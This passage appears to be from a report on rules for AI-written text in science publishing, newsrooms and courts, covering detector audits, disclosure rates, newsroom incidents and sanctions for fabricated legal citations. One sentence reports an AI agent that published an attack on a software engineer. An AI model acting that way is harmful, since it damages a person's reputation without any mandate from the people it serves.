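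NeurIPS went further in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting new results. Authors could use AI for research and copyediting, but had to write the paper substantially themselves. At submission, they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS (2026) then ran the papers through Pangram and compared them with papers from the previous year and from the evaluations and datasets track, which the rule didn't cover.

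| Papers with at least half their text flagged by Pangram | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers, with the new rule in 2026 | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Evaluations and datasets papers | 5.6% | 43.7% |

Comparing the two tracks can't show whether the new rule helped, because they started from such different levels. The share rose by 42 percentage points in the track with the rule and by 38 points in the other, which suggests that the rule did nothing. But the share grew 2.5-fold with the rule and almost eightfold without it, which suggests that the rule helped. The rule didn't come close to eliminating AI text, even though authors had to attest that they had followed it and risked rejection if they hadn't.

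Not all of the flagged papers broke the rule. Pangram can flag a whole window of text when AI wrote only part of it, so the organizers switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The organizers also had an LLM proofread and lightly edit ten passages from 2022, and Pangram flagged none of them. Ten passages are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

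The organizers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, normally with no right of appeal. For another 123, they required authors to prove compliance with a version history showing that the authors had developed the substance without AI and had checked the text afterwards. This shifts the burden of proof to authors, and people who wrote honestly but kept no drafts could find it hard to meet.

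One of the organizers' criteria gave authors a reason to disclose AI use. Papers with 50% to 80% of their text flagged were generally safe if the authors had declared some AI use, but NeurIPS rejected them if the authors had denied it or declared nothing. Only 22 papers were rejected on this ground. About 600 papers had at least half of their text flagged, and roughly 280 of those had at least 80% flagged, which leaves about 320 in the middle range. If the organizers applied their criteria consistently, authors must have declared some AI use for around 300 of these, or more than nine in ten.

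That rate is far higher than the one in 40 that He and Bu estimated for published papers. NeurIPS allowed copyediting, so authors had little to lose by admitting to it, while the penalty for hiding AI use was severe. The disclosure condition predicts that most people will disclose under those terms. But the declarations may have understated what the AI did, and machine learning researchers may be less embarrassed about using it than other authors. Authors also couldn't have been responding to the exact threshold, because the organizers set it after seeing the papers, though they knew that they had to make a declaration and that their papers could be rejected for breaking the rule.

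In May 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a penalty that doesn't depend on AI detectors. It bans authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an LLM wrote, such as invented references or a chatbot's offer to make changes left in the text. After the ban, authors can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. The rule requires authors to check AI output but doesn't limit how much AI they use.

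In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed the ban as a way to fight paper mills, which sell fake or low-quality papers to researchers. Reese Richardson, who also works on research integrity, doubted that arXiv could apply it at scale, citing an estimate of nearly 150,000 invented references on four preprint servers in 2025. Staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals, and if they pursued only a few cases, authors would have little reason to start checking.

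The JAMA Network's 2026 guidance includes outright prohibitions, which also go beyond the 2023 consensus. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether these stricter rules change behavior. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found plenty of documentation of new policies but much less direct evidence of how authors and reviewers adapted to them. The number of papers a conference rejects measures enforcement, but not how many other authors the threat of rejection deterred.

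### Whether to enforce the rules more strictly

Supporters of stricter enforcement think journals have been too forgiving of dishonesty. He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, calls it a lie and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn argues that journals should drop vague exemptions for "light editing" and more quickly retract papers with clearly improper AI use. Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* goes further, arguing that an author who fails to check an AI draft and doesn't properly declare it has falsified research.

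Weak enforcement also leaves editors and reviewers with more work. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal that some of them edit. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and papers with AI text in their abstracts accounted for nearly all of the increase. Decisions on papers submitted since then varied greatly with the amount of AI text.

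| Pangram score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected before review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably judged these papers to be worse without recognizing the text as AI-written. If so, ordinary quality control catches most of the bad papers without any AI rule, but people have to read them first. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* reports that more than 30% of the journal's reviews also contain some AI text, and that these reviews are harder to read and focus less on data.

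The same figures give an estimate of how many promising papers a strict ban could exclude. If the journal had refused every paper that scored above 70%, it would have spared its editors 473 submissions and lost 15 that they thought worth revising. If it had refused every paper above 15%, it would have lost 156 of the 485 papers that it invited authors to revise, or about a third. These losses are upper limits, because some of those authors would have written without AI if the journal had told them to.

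AI text may also be more a sign of a weak paper than a cause of one. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the amount of AI text no longer had a significant effect on decisions. They also found that AI-assisted submissions had grown more at business schools that seemed to reward publication in a list of approved journals. A disclosure rule doesn't change that incentive, and the researchers consider outright bans unrealistic and harmful to research.

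Other critics of enforcement doubt that journals can identify violators fairly. OLH, a publisher of humanities journals, concluded while drafting its policy that editors can no longer tell from a text whether AI wrote it. It also worried that rejecting sound research because the author needed AI to translate it could amount to discrimination. At the AACR journals, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, so penalties for AI text would fall mainly on authors elsewhere.

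Some reformers would replace detectors with records by requiring authors to submit every prompt and response. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that journals couldn't enforce this rule, that the people it targets could easily evade it, and that even honest researchers would sometimes be unable to comply. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, one of the two journals in He and Bu's sample with an open policy, doesn't ask authors about AI because its editors can't screen for it consistently.

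These objections are strongest against punishing undisclosed polishing, which editors can rarely prove and many journals would have allowed anyway. They are much weaker against arXiv's rule, because anyone can check whether a reference exists, and using a chatbot doesn't excuse an author for inventing one. The difficulty is the work of checking, which journals could reduce by having software look up every reference at submission.

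## Newsrooms: audits of published articles and disputes over house rules

A journal has weeks to question its authors and look for problems before it accepts a paper, while a newsroom often has only hours. The newsroom relies on editors who know the writers and on instructions it gave them in advance, and outsiders have little say in those instructions. *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), an article in the journalism magazine CJR, describes news organizations as left to decide on their own rules.

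### Codes, house rules and union contracts

According to Noveck, the Society of Professional Journalists last revised its code 12 years ago, and the new draft has 967 words. A code that short has room for principles but not for specific rules, such as whether a chatbot may suggest a headline. News organizations set those rules in house guidelines.

The Associated Press (AP) changed its AI rules quickly. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* set out the 2023 guidelines partly as advice. AP would "urge" staff not to put confidential information into AI tools and "encourage" them to make sure that material from other sources contained no AI content. AP later relaxed its ban on publishing ChatGPT's writing. It began trials in which AI translated stories into Spanish, summarized them and suggested headlines, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*.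 A journalist would check the results, and AP promised to tell readers about the translations. By July 2026, journalists could also use AI for early research and transcription, but not to replace original reporting or fact-checking, according to MediaPost.

*The New York Times* has much stricter AI rules for freelancers than for staff. It bars freelancers from using generative AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase your writing", according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). Staff have separate guidelines and a set of approved tools.

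Nearly all the newsroom guidelines that De-Lima-Santos and colleagues analyzed from 17 countries require a person to supervise the AI, according to *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms that cites their work. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) is slightly less strict. Journalists "remain responsible for everything we produce and publish", but some material, such as a chatbot's replies to readers, can appear without prior review if the newsroom has put safeguards in place.

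Guidelines may also encourage AI use. In interviews for *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dutch journalists often described guidelines as guardrails that gave them the confidence to test new tools. But constant changes to guidelines left journalists unsure what they were allowed to do, according to research by Dodds and colleagues cited in *The GenAI Catch-22*.

Union contracts restrict management rather than reporters. CJR's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* describes one that journalists at ABC News ratified. Under the contract, the company can't lay off current employees because of generative AI. It must also notify the union before bringing AI systems into the newsroom and negotiate over their effects.

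### 186,507 newspaper articles

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the AI detector Pangram to examine 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and about 4% mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others didn't. The mixed label doesn't show whether a reporter wrote the story and had a chatbot tidy it, or a chatbot wrote it and the reporter edited it.

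Two of the eight authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, developed Pangram, so they have an interest in its reputation. But the evidence that it rarely flags human-written news is fairly good. Pangram's own figure for its false positive rate is 0.001%, and Jabarian and Imas measured 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 articles it flagged in 2025 would be false alarms.

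A second detector, GPTZero, gave a similar overall estimate, but its labels differed from Pangram's on many individual articles. It flagged 392 of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 10 of 500 that Pangram had labeled human. If those proportions held for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged between 6% and 10% of all articles, depending on how many of the mixed ones it flagged.

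The most quoted result is the gap between large and small papers, which looks much smaller when each newspaper counts once.

| Share of articles flagged | Print circulation of 100,000 or more | Smaller papers |
|---|---|---|
| All articles pooled | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| Average newspaper | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Median newspaper | 1.8% | 2.9% |

The comparison included only 24 large papers, so a few that publish a great deal and use little AI can dominate the pooled figure. The difference is significant in a test of averages (*p* = 0.03) but not in a test of ranks (*p* = 0.63). Many small papers use little or no AI, while a minority use a lot. The circulation figures cover about half of the newspapers and mostly date from 2019.

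Russell and colleagues suggest that large national papers place stricter editorial limits on automation. That is plausible, but they had no data on what any paper enforced. Large papers also have more reporters and can more easily afford to have them write everything.

AI use also appears to vary widely by owner. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at papers belonging to Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and less than 1% at those of Hearst and of Nash Holdings, which owns *The Washington Post*. Advance Publications used AI mainly for weather reports, and it discloses this use. Pangram flagged 81% of those reports. At Boone's papers, it flagged 68% of science and technology stories and 56% of lifestyle stories. These patterns look more like the result of company decisions than of individual reporters' choices. If so, a professional norm aimed at reporters would have little effect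 on much of this AI text.

Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, against 8% of those in English. Machine translation could explain the gap, so Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation generally made AI text harder to detect, but it also caused false alarms at rates that varied with the language. Of 100 articles that Pangram had labeled human in English, it flagged 4 after translation into Dutch and 28 after translation into Japanese. The researchers treat the comparison between languages as exploratory.

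The researchers also checked facts by hand in 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. In an article about its own history, *The Advocate-Messenger* said it prints five days a week, but it prints twice a week. Any editor there could have caught the error, which suggests nobody did the review that nearly all guidelines require. AI may not have caused all the extra errors, since papers that rely on it may also have fewer editors.

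### Guest writers and ten veteran reporters

Russell and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 44,803 opinion pieces from three national newspapers and found that the share it flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, it flagged opinion pieces at about six times the rate of news stories from the same papers.

| Share flagged, June–September 2025 | Opinion | News |
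|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| *The New York Times* | 2.94% | 1.80% |

Guest contributors account for most of this. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists stayed below 0.5%. Ellickson's theory of close-knit groups would predict this difference, because a columnist works with the same editors for years and has a reputation among colleagues to lose, whereas a senator who writes one article doesn't. Another possible explanation is that many senators and chief executives already had aides to draft their articles, and the aides may have started using chatbots.

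Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors to state whether they used AI. Journals have tried this, but few authors disclose using it.

The researchers also followed ten veteran reporters over time, using 20,132 of their articles from 14 newspapers. Pangram flagged essentially none of the articles from before ChatGPT, then 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. The share flagged reached 90% for one reporter and stayed near 2% for another. None of the ten told readers about using AI, and none replied when the researchers wrote to them about it.

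These ten reporters aren't representative of the profession, because the researchers picked people who already had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. Only about 4% of the 34,608 writers in the main collection had any flagged articles. The ten cases do show that decades in a profession with strong norms about honesty don't guarantee disclosure. The reporters' earlier articles also make it unlikely that the detector was reacting to their natural style.

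### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to see how often newspapers disclose their use of AI. Seven of the articles disclosed it. The researchers also looked for a public AI policy on each newspaper's website. Twelve newspapers allowed AI under conditions, two banned it, and 186 had no public policy.

Most of the 193 papers without a disclosure had published no AI rule to break, and a story that a chatbot had only proofread might need no label even at a paper with a policy. But at least five of the 12 papers with permissive policies ran a flagged article without a disclosure, even if all seven disclosures came from that group.

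The two papers with bans were the *New York Post* and *The Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper that calls generative AI for content production "unacceptable in all circumstances" and says editors can fire staff who use it. A flagged article doesn't prove that staff broke the ban, because the flag may be false or the AI text may have come from outside the newsroom. If about one flag in ninety is false, a sample of 200 flagged articles should contain about two false flags.

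Nobody seems to have compared AI use at newspapers with and without a policy. Russell and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and their sample of 200 articles can't be used for it because every newspaper in it had at least one flagged article. So it remains unknown whether a newsroom policy reduces AI use, increases disclosure or prevents errors.

Even a full comparison of papers with and without public policies could mislead, because companies that plan to use a lot of AI have more reason to write a policy. Papers with policies could easily show more AI text as a result. PennLive, for example, has a public policy and belongs to Advance, which automates most of its weather reports. Some newsrooms also have internal guidelines, and a search of websites would count them as having none.

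A better study would record when each newspaper adopted its policy and compare its articles before and after that date with those of papers under the same owner that had no policy. The article data for this now exist. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), from the project's website, lists an extension through June 12, 2026, and a rescoring of all the articles with a newer version of Pangram, so a change of detector wouldn't distort the comparison. Researchers would still need to find out when hundreds of newspapers adopted their policies.

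### Invented quotes, invented books and an arbitration

Without such a study, the best evidence on enforcement comes from individual cases. They can show how a breach was discovered and what the organization did next, but not how many breaches went undiscovered.

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about an AI agent that had published an attack on a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the story attributed to him, Futurism reports. Within two days the site had taken the story down. The site explained in *Retraction of article containing fabricated quotations* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, contrary to the site's written policy. Editors reviewed other recent work and found no further problems. The site then fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated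 Quotes*.

The reporter covered AI for a living, and Ars Technica had warned for years about relying on it too much, so ignorance of the risk can't have been the problem. The written policy didn't prevent the error, but it gave editors a standard to apply once Shambaugh had spoken up. In April the site published *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026), a version of its internal policy for readers. Outsiders can't tell whether its staff now check quotations more carefully.

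*The New York Times* had a similar embarrassment in May 2026, when a correction revealed that an article by its Canada bureau chief contained a quotation that AI had made up. Later that month, Arab News reports, the paper reminded freelancers of its ban, which doesn't cover staff such as the bureau chief. Other incidents may have prompted the warning, but restating a rule doesn't make breaches easier to detect. If the reminder changes anything, it will probably be among freelancers who didn't know the rule or didn't think the paper was serious about it.

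In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The supplement came from King Features, a syndicate that sells material to many newspapers, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran it as well. A freelancer had used a chatbot to compile the list and had not checked it. Readers noticed the fake books, and photographs of the page spread on social media.

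King Features, the supplier, said it had a strict policy against AI-created content, and it stopped working with the freelancer. Nobody in the *Sun-Times* newsroom had reviewed the pages before they ran under the paper's name. The paper removed the supplement from its digital edition and promised to label outside material clearly and hold it to the newsroom's own standards. King Features belongs to Hearst, whose newspapers had one of the lowest AI rates in the audit that same summer, so a company's restraint in its own newsrooms evidently doesn't extend to everything it sells.

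AI text also reaches newspapers in less visible ways. Russell and colleagues found groups of articles that were exact or near copies, usually because papers share wire stories. Pangram flagged 3.1% of the exact copies but 14.3% of the near copies, perhaps because some papers have AI rewrite shared stories. Among articles that Pangram labeled human and that contained a quotation long enough to test, 3.4% had at least one flagged quotation. Press officers may have written those quotations with a chatbot, in which case the reporters published AI text without breaking any house rule.

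The clearest change in behavior came from a union contract. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would materially affect their jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. That August the union filed grievances over two products. One posted automatic summaries of live political events on the homepage, starting with the Democratic convention. The other let paying subscribers generate policy reports that cited the journalists' work.

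An arbitrator, a private judge whose decision the contract makes binding, ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that POLITICO had not given proper notice and that no editor had reviewed either product's output, despite factual errors. If accuracy and accountability are the baseline, he wrote, then AI as used here "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". After months of talks, POLITICO agreed to close the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). Both accounts come from the winning side, which had an incentive to present the ruling as sweeping.

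The arbitrator enforced a requirement for human oversight, which appears in almost every newsroom's guidelines. At most newspapers, management both writes that rule and decides whether to follow it. At Politico, the rule was in the union contract, so the union, which wanted it followed, could take the company to arbitration. The breach was also easy to see because the summaries appeared at the top of the homepage. A contract like this would do much less about a reporter who privately asks a chatbot to draft a story, and the union might well defend that reporter against dismissal. Enforcement was also slow, taking more than a year from the first grievances to the ruling.

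A misquoted engineer, newspaper readers and Politico's own staff exposed the problems in these cases without needing an AI detector. Each case also involved false content, or a product that produced it, rather than a missing disclosure. Newsrooms have punished writers for publishing false material, but there is little sign that they punish writers for using AI without disclosure when the published material is accurate.

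Most errors probably never lead to a retraction that anyone outside the paper notices. If 41% of the articles that Pangram labeled AI-generated contained a false claim, American newspapers in the audit published about 4,000 such articles in three months. By the same calculation, they published about 8,500 articles with errors among those labeled human-written, because there were so many more of them. Both figures are rough, since each is based on 100 articles. But a duty to verify all copy would cover far more errors than one that applies only when a reporter has used AI.

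### What the law requires

Few places legally require news organizations to disclose AI use. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Because almost all newsroom guidelines already require human review, a newspaper that follows its own guidelines will rarely have to label such text. Prajod notes that some outlets disclose AI use anyway, out of professional principle.

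The exception gives publishers a reason to review AI text, and that review may protect readers better than a label would. It also relies heavily on trust, because a finished article doesn't show how carefully the editor reviewed it.

A bill proposed in New York, the NY FAIR News Act, would go further. It would require news organizations to label content that generative AI had substantially created and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. They would have to disclose AI use even after this review, whereas in Europe review removes that duty. If admitting AI use makes readers trust a writer less, as it did in most of the experiments, publishers would have a reason to decide that AI's contribution was not quite "substantial".

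## Courts: sanctions, certification orders and fabricated citations

Courts are the strictest setting for AI use. A lawyer who cites an invented case answers to a judge, who can fine the lawyer, strike the brief or refer the lawyer to the state bar for discipline, whereas a newspaper that prints an invented quotation answers mainly to its readers. Courts are also the setting where a breach is easiest to prove, because lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a decision exists. Nobody has to prove that the lawyer used AI. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which a legal data company compiles from court orders, reports that a federal appeals court publicly admonished a lawyer in March 2026 for citing three nonexistent cases, though the court did not decide where the cases had come from.

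### Rule 11 and *Mata v. Avianca*

The duty to check court filings is much older than chatbots. In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, and a lawyer's signature vouches that it was made. The rule also binds people who represent themselves. State courts and federal appeals courts have similar powers under other rules.

*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts how Rule 11 has been both weaker and stricter than it is now. Under the original 1938 version, courts punished only bad faith, and rarely did so in the first forty years. In 1983 the Supreme Court switched to an objective test of reasonableness and made sanctions mandatory. Critics said this discouraged novel arguments and led to a great deal of litigation over sanctions. In 1993 the Court made sanctions optional again and limited them to what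 is enough to deter. It also created a "safe harbor", which gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing before their opponent can seek sanctions.

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, was the first prominent case about citations fabricated by AI. Lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT to answer the airline's motion to dismiss, and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. After the airline's lawyers and the judge couldn't find the decisions, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, fined the two of them and their firm $5,000 in total, and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named on the fake opinions.

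### Certification orders and ethics opinions

After *Mata*, individual judges began to issue certification orders. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued one of the earliest (National Law Review). A typical order, from a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires filers to vouch for any AI-written text and every citation in it (Yeary, 2026). Some judges also want to know which tool the lawyer used. Others threaten specific penalties, such as referral to the state bar (Law360, *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*). Judge Kang told Law360 that lawyers kept pleading ignorance of the risk, and that he saw his order partly as a way to educate them (*Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*).

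In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule for all its cases that would have required filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the output. Many lawyers commented that they were already responsible for accuracy, and the court dropped the plan in June 2024, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

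A month later the American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organization, published Formal Opinion 512. It advises lawyers to understand the AI tools they use, or consult someone who does, and to review any output carefully before giving it to a court. Managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on AI for their firms. The opinion carries no penalty of its own, but it interprets model ethics rules that most states have adopted in some form. Lawyers who ignore it therefore risk discipline under their state's version of those rules, which gives the opinion more force than a typical newsroom guideline.

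In 2026 several states moved toward writing the duty to check citations into their general rules. In May the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes two proposals. The State Bar of California wants its ethics rule on honesty toward courts to require lawyers to verify their citations. In Texas, anyone who signs a filing would have to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings (the points of law a court decided) are not fabricated. Lawyers can satisfy these verification duties without saying anything about AI.

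Canada's Federal Court relied on disclosure instead. Since 2023 it has required a signed declaration with any document that was prepared for a case and contains AI-generated content. The declaration is mainly meant to notify the court and the other parties, and the court promised not to draw negative conclusions from it (Federal Court of Canada, 2024). Yet compliance has been "almost non-existent", according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. Chief Justice Paul Crampton says that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands, though some of them may use it only for tasks that need no declaration.

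The court's promise covers only its own judges. National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* points out that opposing lawyers may read a declared filing much more carefully. This helps the court, but it gives the filer a reason not to declare AI use. Crampton has since said that the court "won't hesitate" to make lawyers pay costs for undisclosed AI use, according to Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*. The threat raises the penalty for hiding AI use, but hidden use is still just as hard to detect when the citations are accurate.

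### From $5,000 to $110,000

US penalties have become more varied since *Mata*, and the largest have become much larger. Most of these examples come from Vaquill's tracker.

| Case | Date | What the lawyers filed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | June 2023 | Invented decisions, then fake copies of them | $5,000 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama | July 2025 | Five problematic citations | No fine; three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar |
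| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | 15 invented cases and several invented quotations | $110,204; the clients' claims dismissed |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements | $2,500 |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit | March 2026 | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees and double costs |
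| *United States v. Farris*, Sixth Circuit | April 2026 | Three invented quotations and two misstated holdings | No pay for the appeal; removal from the case; referral for possible discipline |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | Several invented cases and misattributed quotations | $2,500 each for two lawyers; six-month suspension from practice in that court |

Most of the sanctions in *Couvrette* were compensation, with $94,704 covering the opponents' legal fees. The other $15,500 was a fine, which the judge set at $500 for each of the 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each of eight fake quotations.

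The usual penalty is still small. Vaquill (2026) counted 587 US cases involving lawyers in the main public database of such decisions. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than $1, and the median payment was $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*. About one in five cases led to a professional sanction. So if sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, that is mostly evidence about mild sanctions.

Several courts also made the penalty depend on how honestly the lawyer responded when challenged. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer's first explanation didn't mention AI, and the judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. In *Lnu*, a lawyer told the court three times that AI had not been used, then said it might have been. The *Farris* court gave the lawyer credit for a prompt and candid answer but still denied him payment. This approach gives lawyers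 a reason to admit AI use after someone finds an error, but not to disclose it beforehand.

### Whether sanctions have failed

The database belongs to Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Demir reports that by October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters worldwide, 1,264 of them from 2026. Rodriguez concludes from the rising number of cases that current sanctions don't deter lawyers, and many judges agree. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

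The number of cases has risen, so sanctions haven't stopped lawyers from filing fake citations. Sanctions may still have deterred some lawyers, but nobody knows how many would have filed fake citations without them, and the number of cases can rise for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin, 2026) is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but didn't write about. Most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the legal databases, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out, but in June 2026 about 720 of the US cases in Charlotin's database were federal and only 340 were from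 state courts. The total also depends on the persistence of Charlotin, who told Bloomberg Government, "It's really starting to feel a bit too much."

AI use has grown as well. In a survey published in March 2025, 54% of lawyers at private US firms said they used generative AI for work, according to Rodriguez. That November, Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reported that nearly 70% of lawyers used AI for legal research. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't reliably measure growth. Still, the number of lawyers using AI can't have risen as fast as the number of database entries involving US lawyers, which went from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Lawyers who already used AI may have started to use it for more of their filings.

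Some of the models also became less reliable at citing cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations were fake or mismatched in the GPT-3.5 models. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best GPT-4o model of 2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document. If a lawyer files an AI-drafted brief with 20 unchecked citations, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is fake or mismatched is 22% at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate.

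Opponents also have more reason to look for errors, because they have realized that they can ask to be paid for the time they spend exposing fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In one Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the errors. Similarly, in the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who caught overgrazing kept half the fines. Paying opponents to find errors should deter carelessness, since research on crime suggests that the chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the penalty. But in the short run it also uncovers more cases, which makes deterrence look weaker than it is.

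The number of fabricated-citation cases involving US lawyers is still rising, but its growth rate has fallen. The database had 361 entries for 2026 by early October, a pace of about 465 a year. That is a little more than twice the 2025 total, whereas the previous increase was almost fifteenfold. Sanctions may have contributed to the slowdown, but growth this fast usually slows anyway.

### How common fake citations are

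Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the database with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023 and reports one documented incident per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the count includes only errors that someone caught and that the 40 million cases include many in which nobody used AI.

The rate appears much higher in federal courts, where decisions are easier to find. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 federal cases with AI errors in 2025. Recent federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions, have averaged about 151,000 a year, so there was roughly one case with an AI error for every 400 new ones. This figure is also crude, because some of the 367 cases began in earlier years or weren't civil cases. Still, a rate about a hundred times Clio's suggests that many errors in state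 courts go uncounted.

Neither figure measures how often lawyers who use AI fail to check its output. To measure that, someone would have to draw a random sample of filings, look up every citation, and find out which filers had used AI.

There also appears to be no published comparison of courts with and without certification orders. One should be possible, because many federal courts assign cases to judges largely by lottery, and often only some judges in a district have issued an order. Researchers could compare the filings that each group of judges receives. They would have to check the citations in those filings rather than count sanctions, because judges who issue orders probably also look harder for errors. Those judges could impose more sanctions even if their orders reduced the number of false citations.

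### Lawyers and people without lawyers

People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers. They have no law license or professional reputation to lose, so if sanctions were deterring lawyers, lawyers' share of the cases should be falling. Cronkite News (2025), eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren’t as Bad as You Think* (2026) and Vaquill each counted the US entries in Charlotin's database.

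| US entries to date | Lawyers | Self-represented | Lawyers' share of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 128 | 189 | 40% |
| March 2026 | 257 | 412 | 38% |
| October 2026 | 587 | 885 | 40% |

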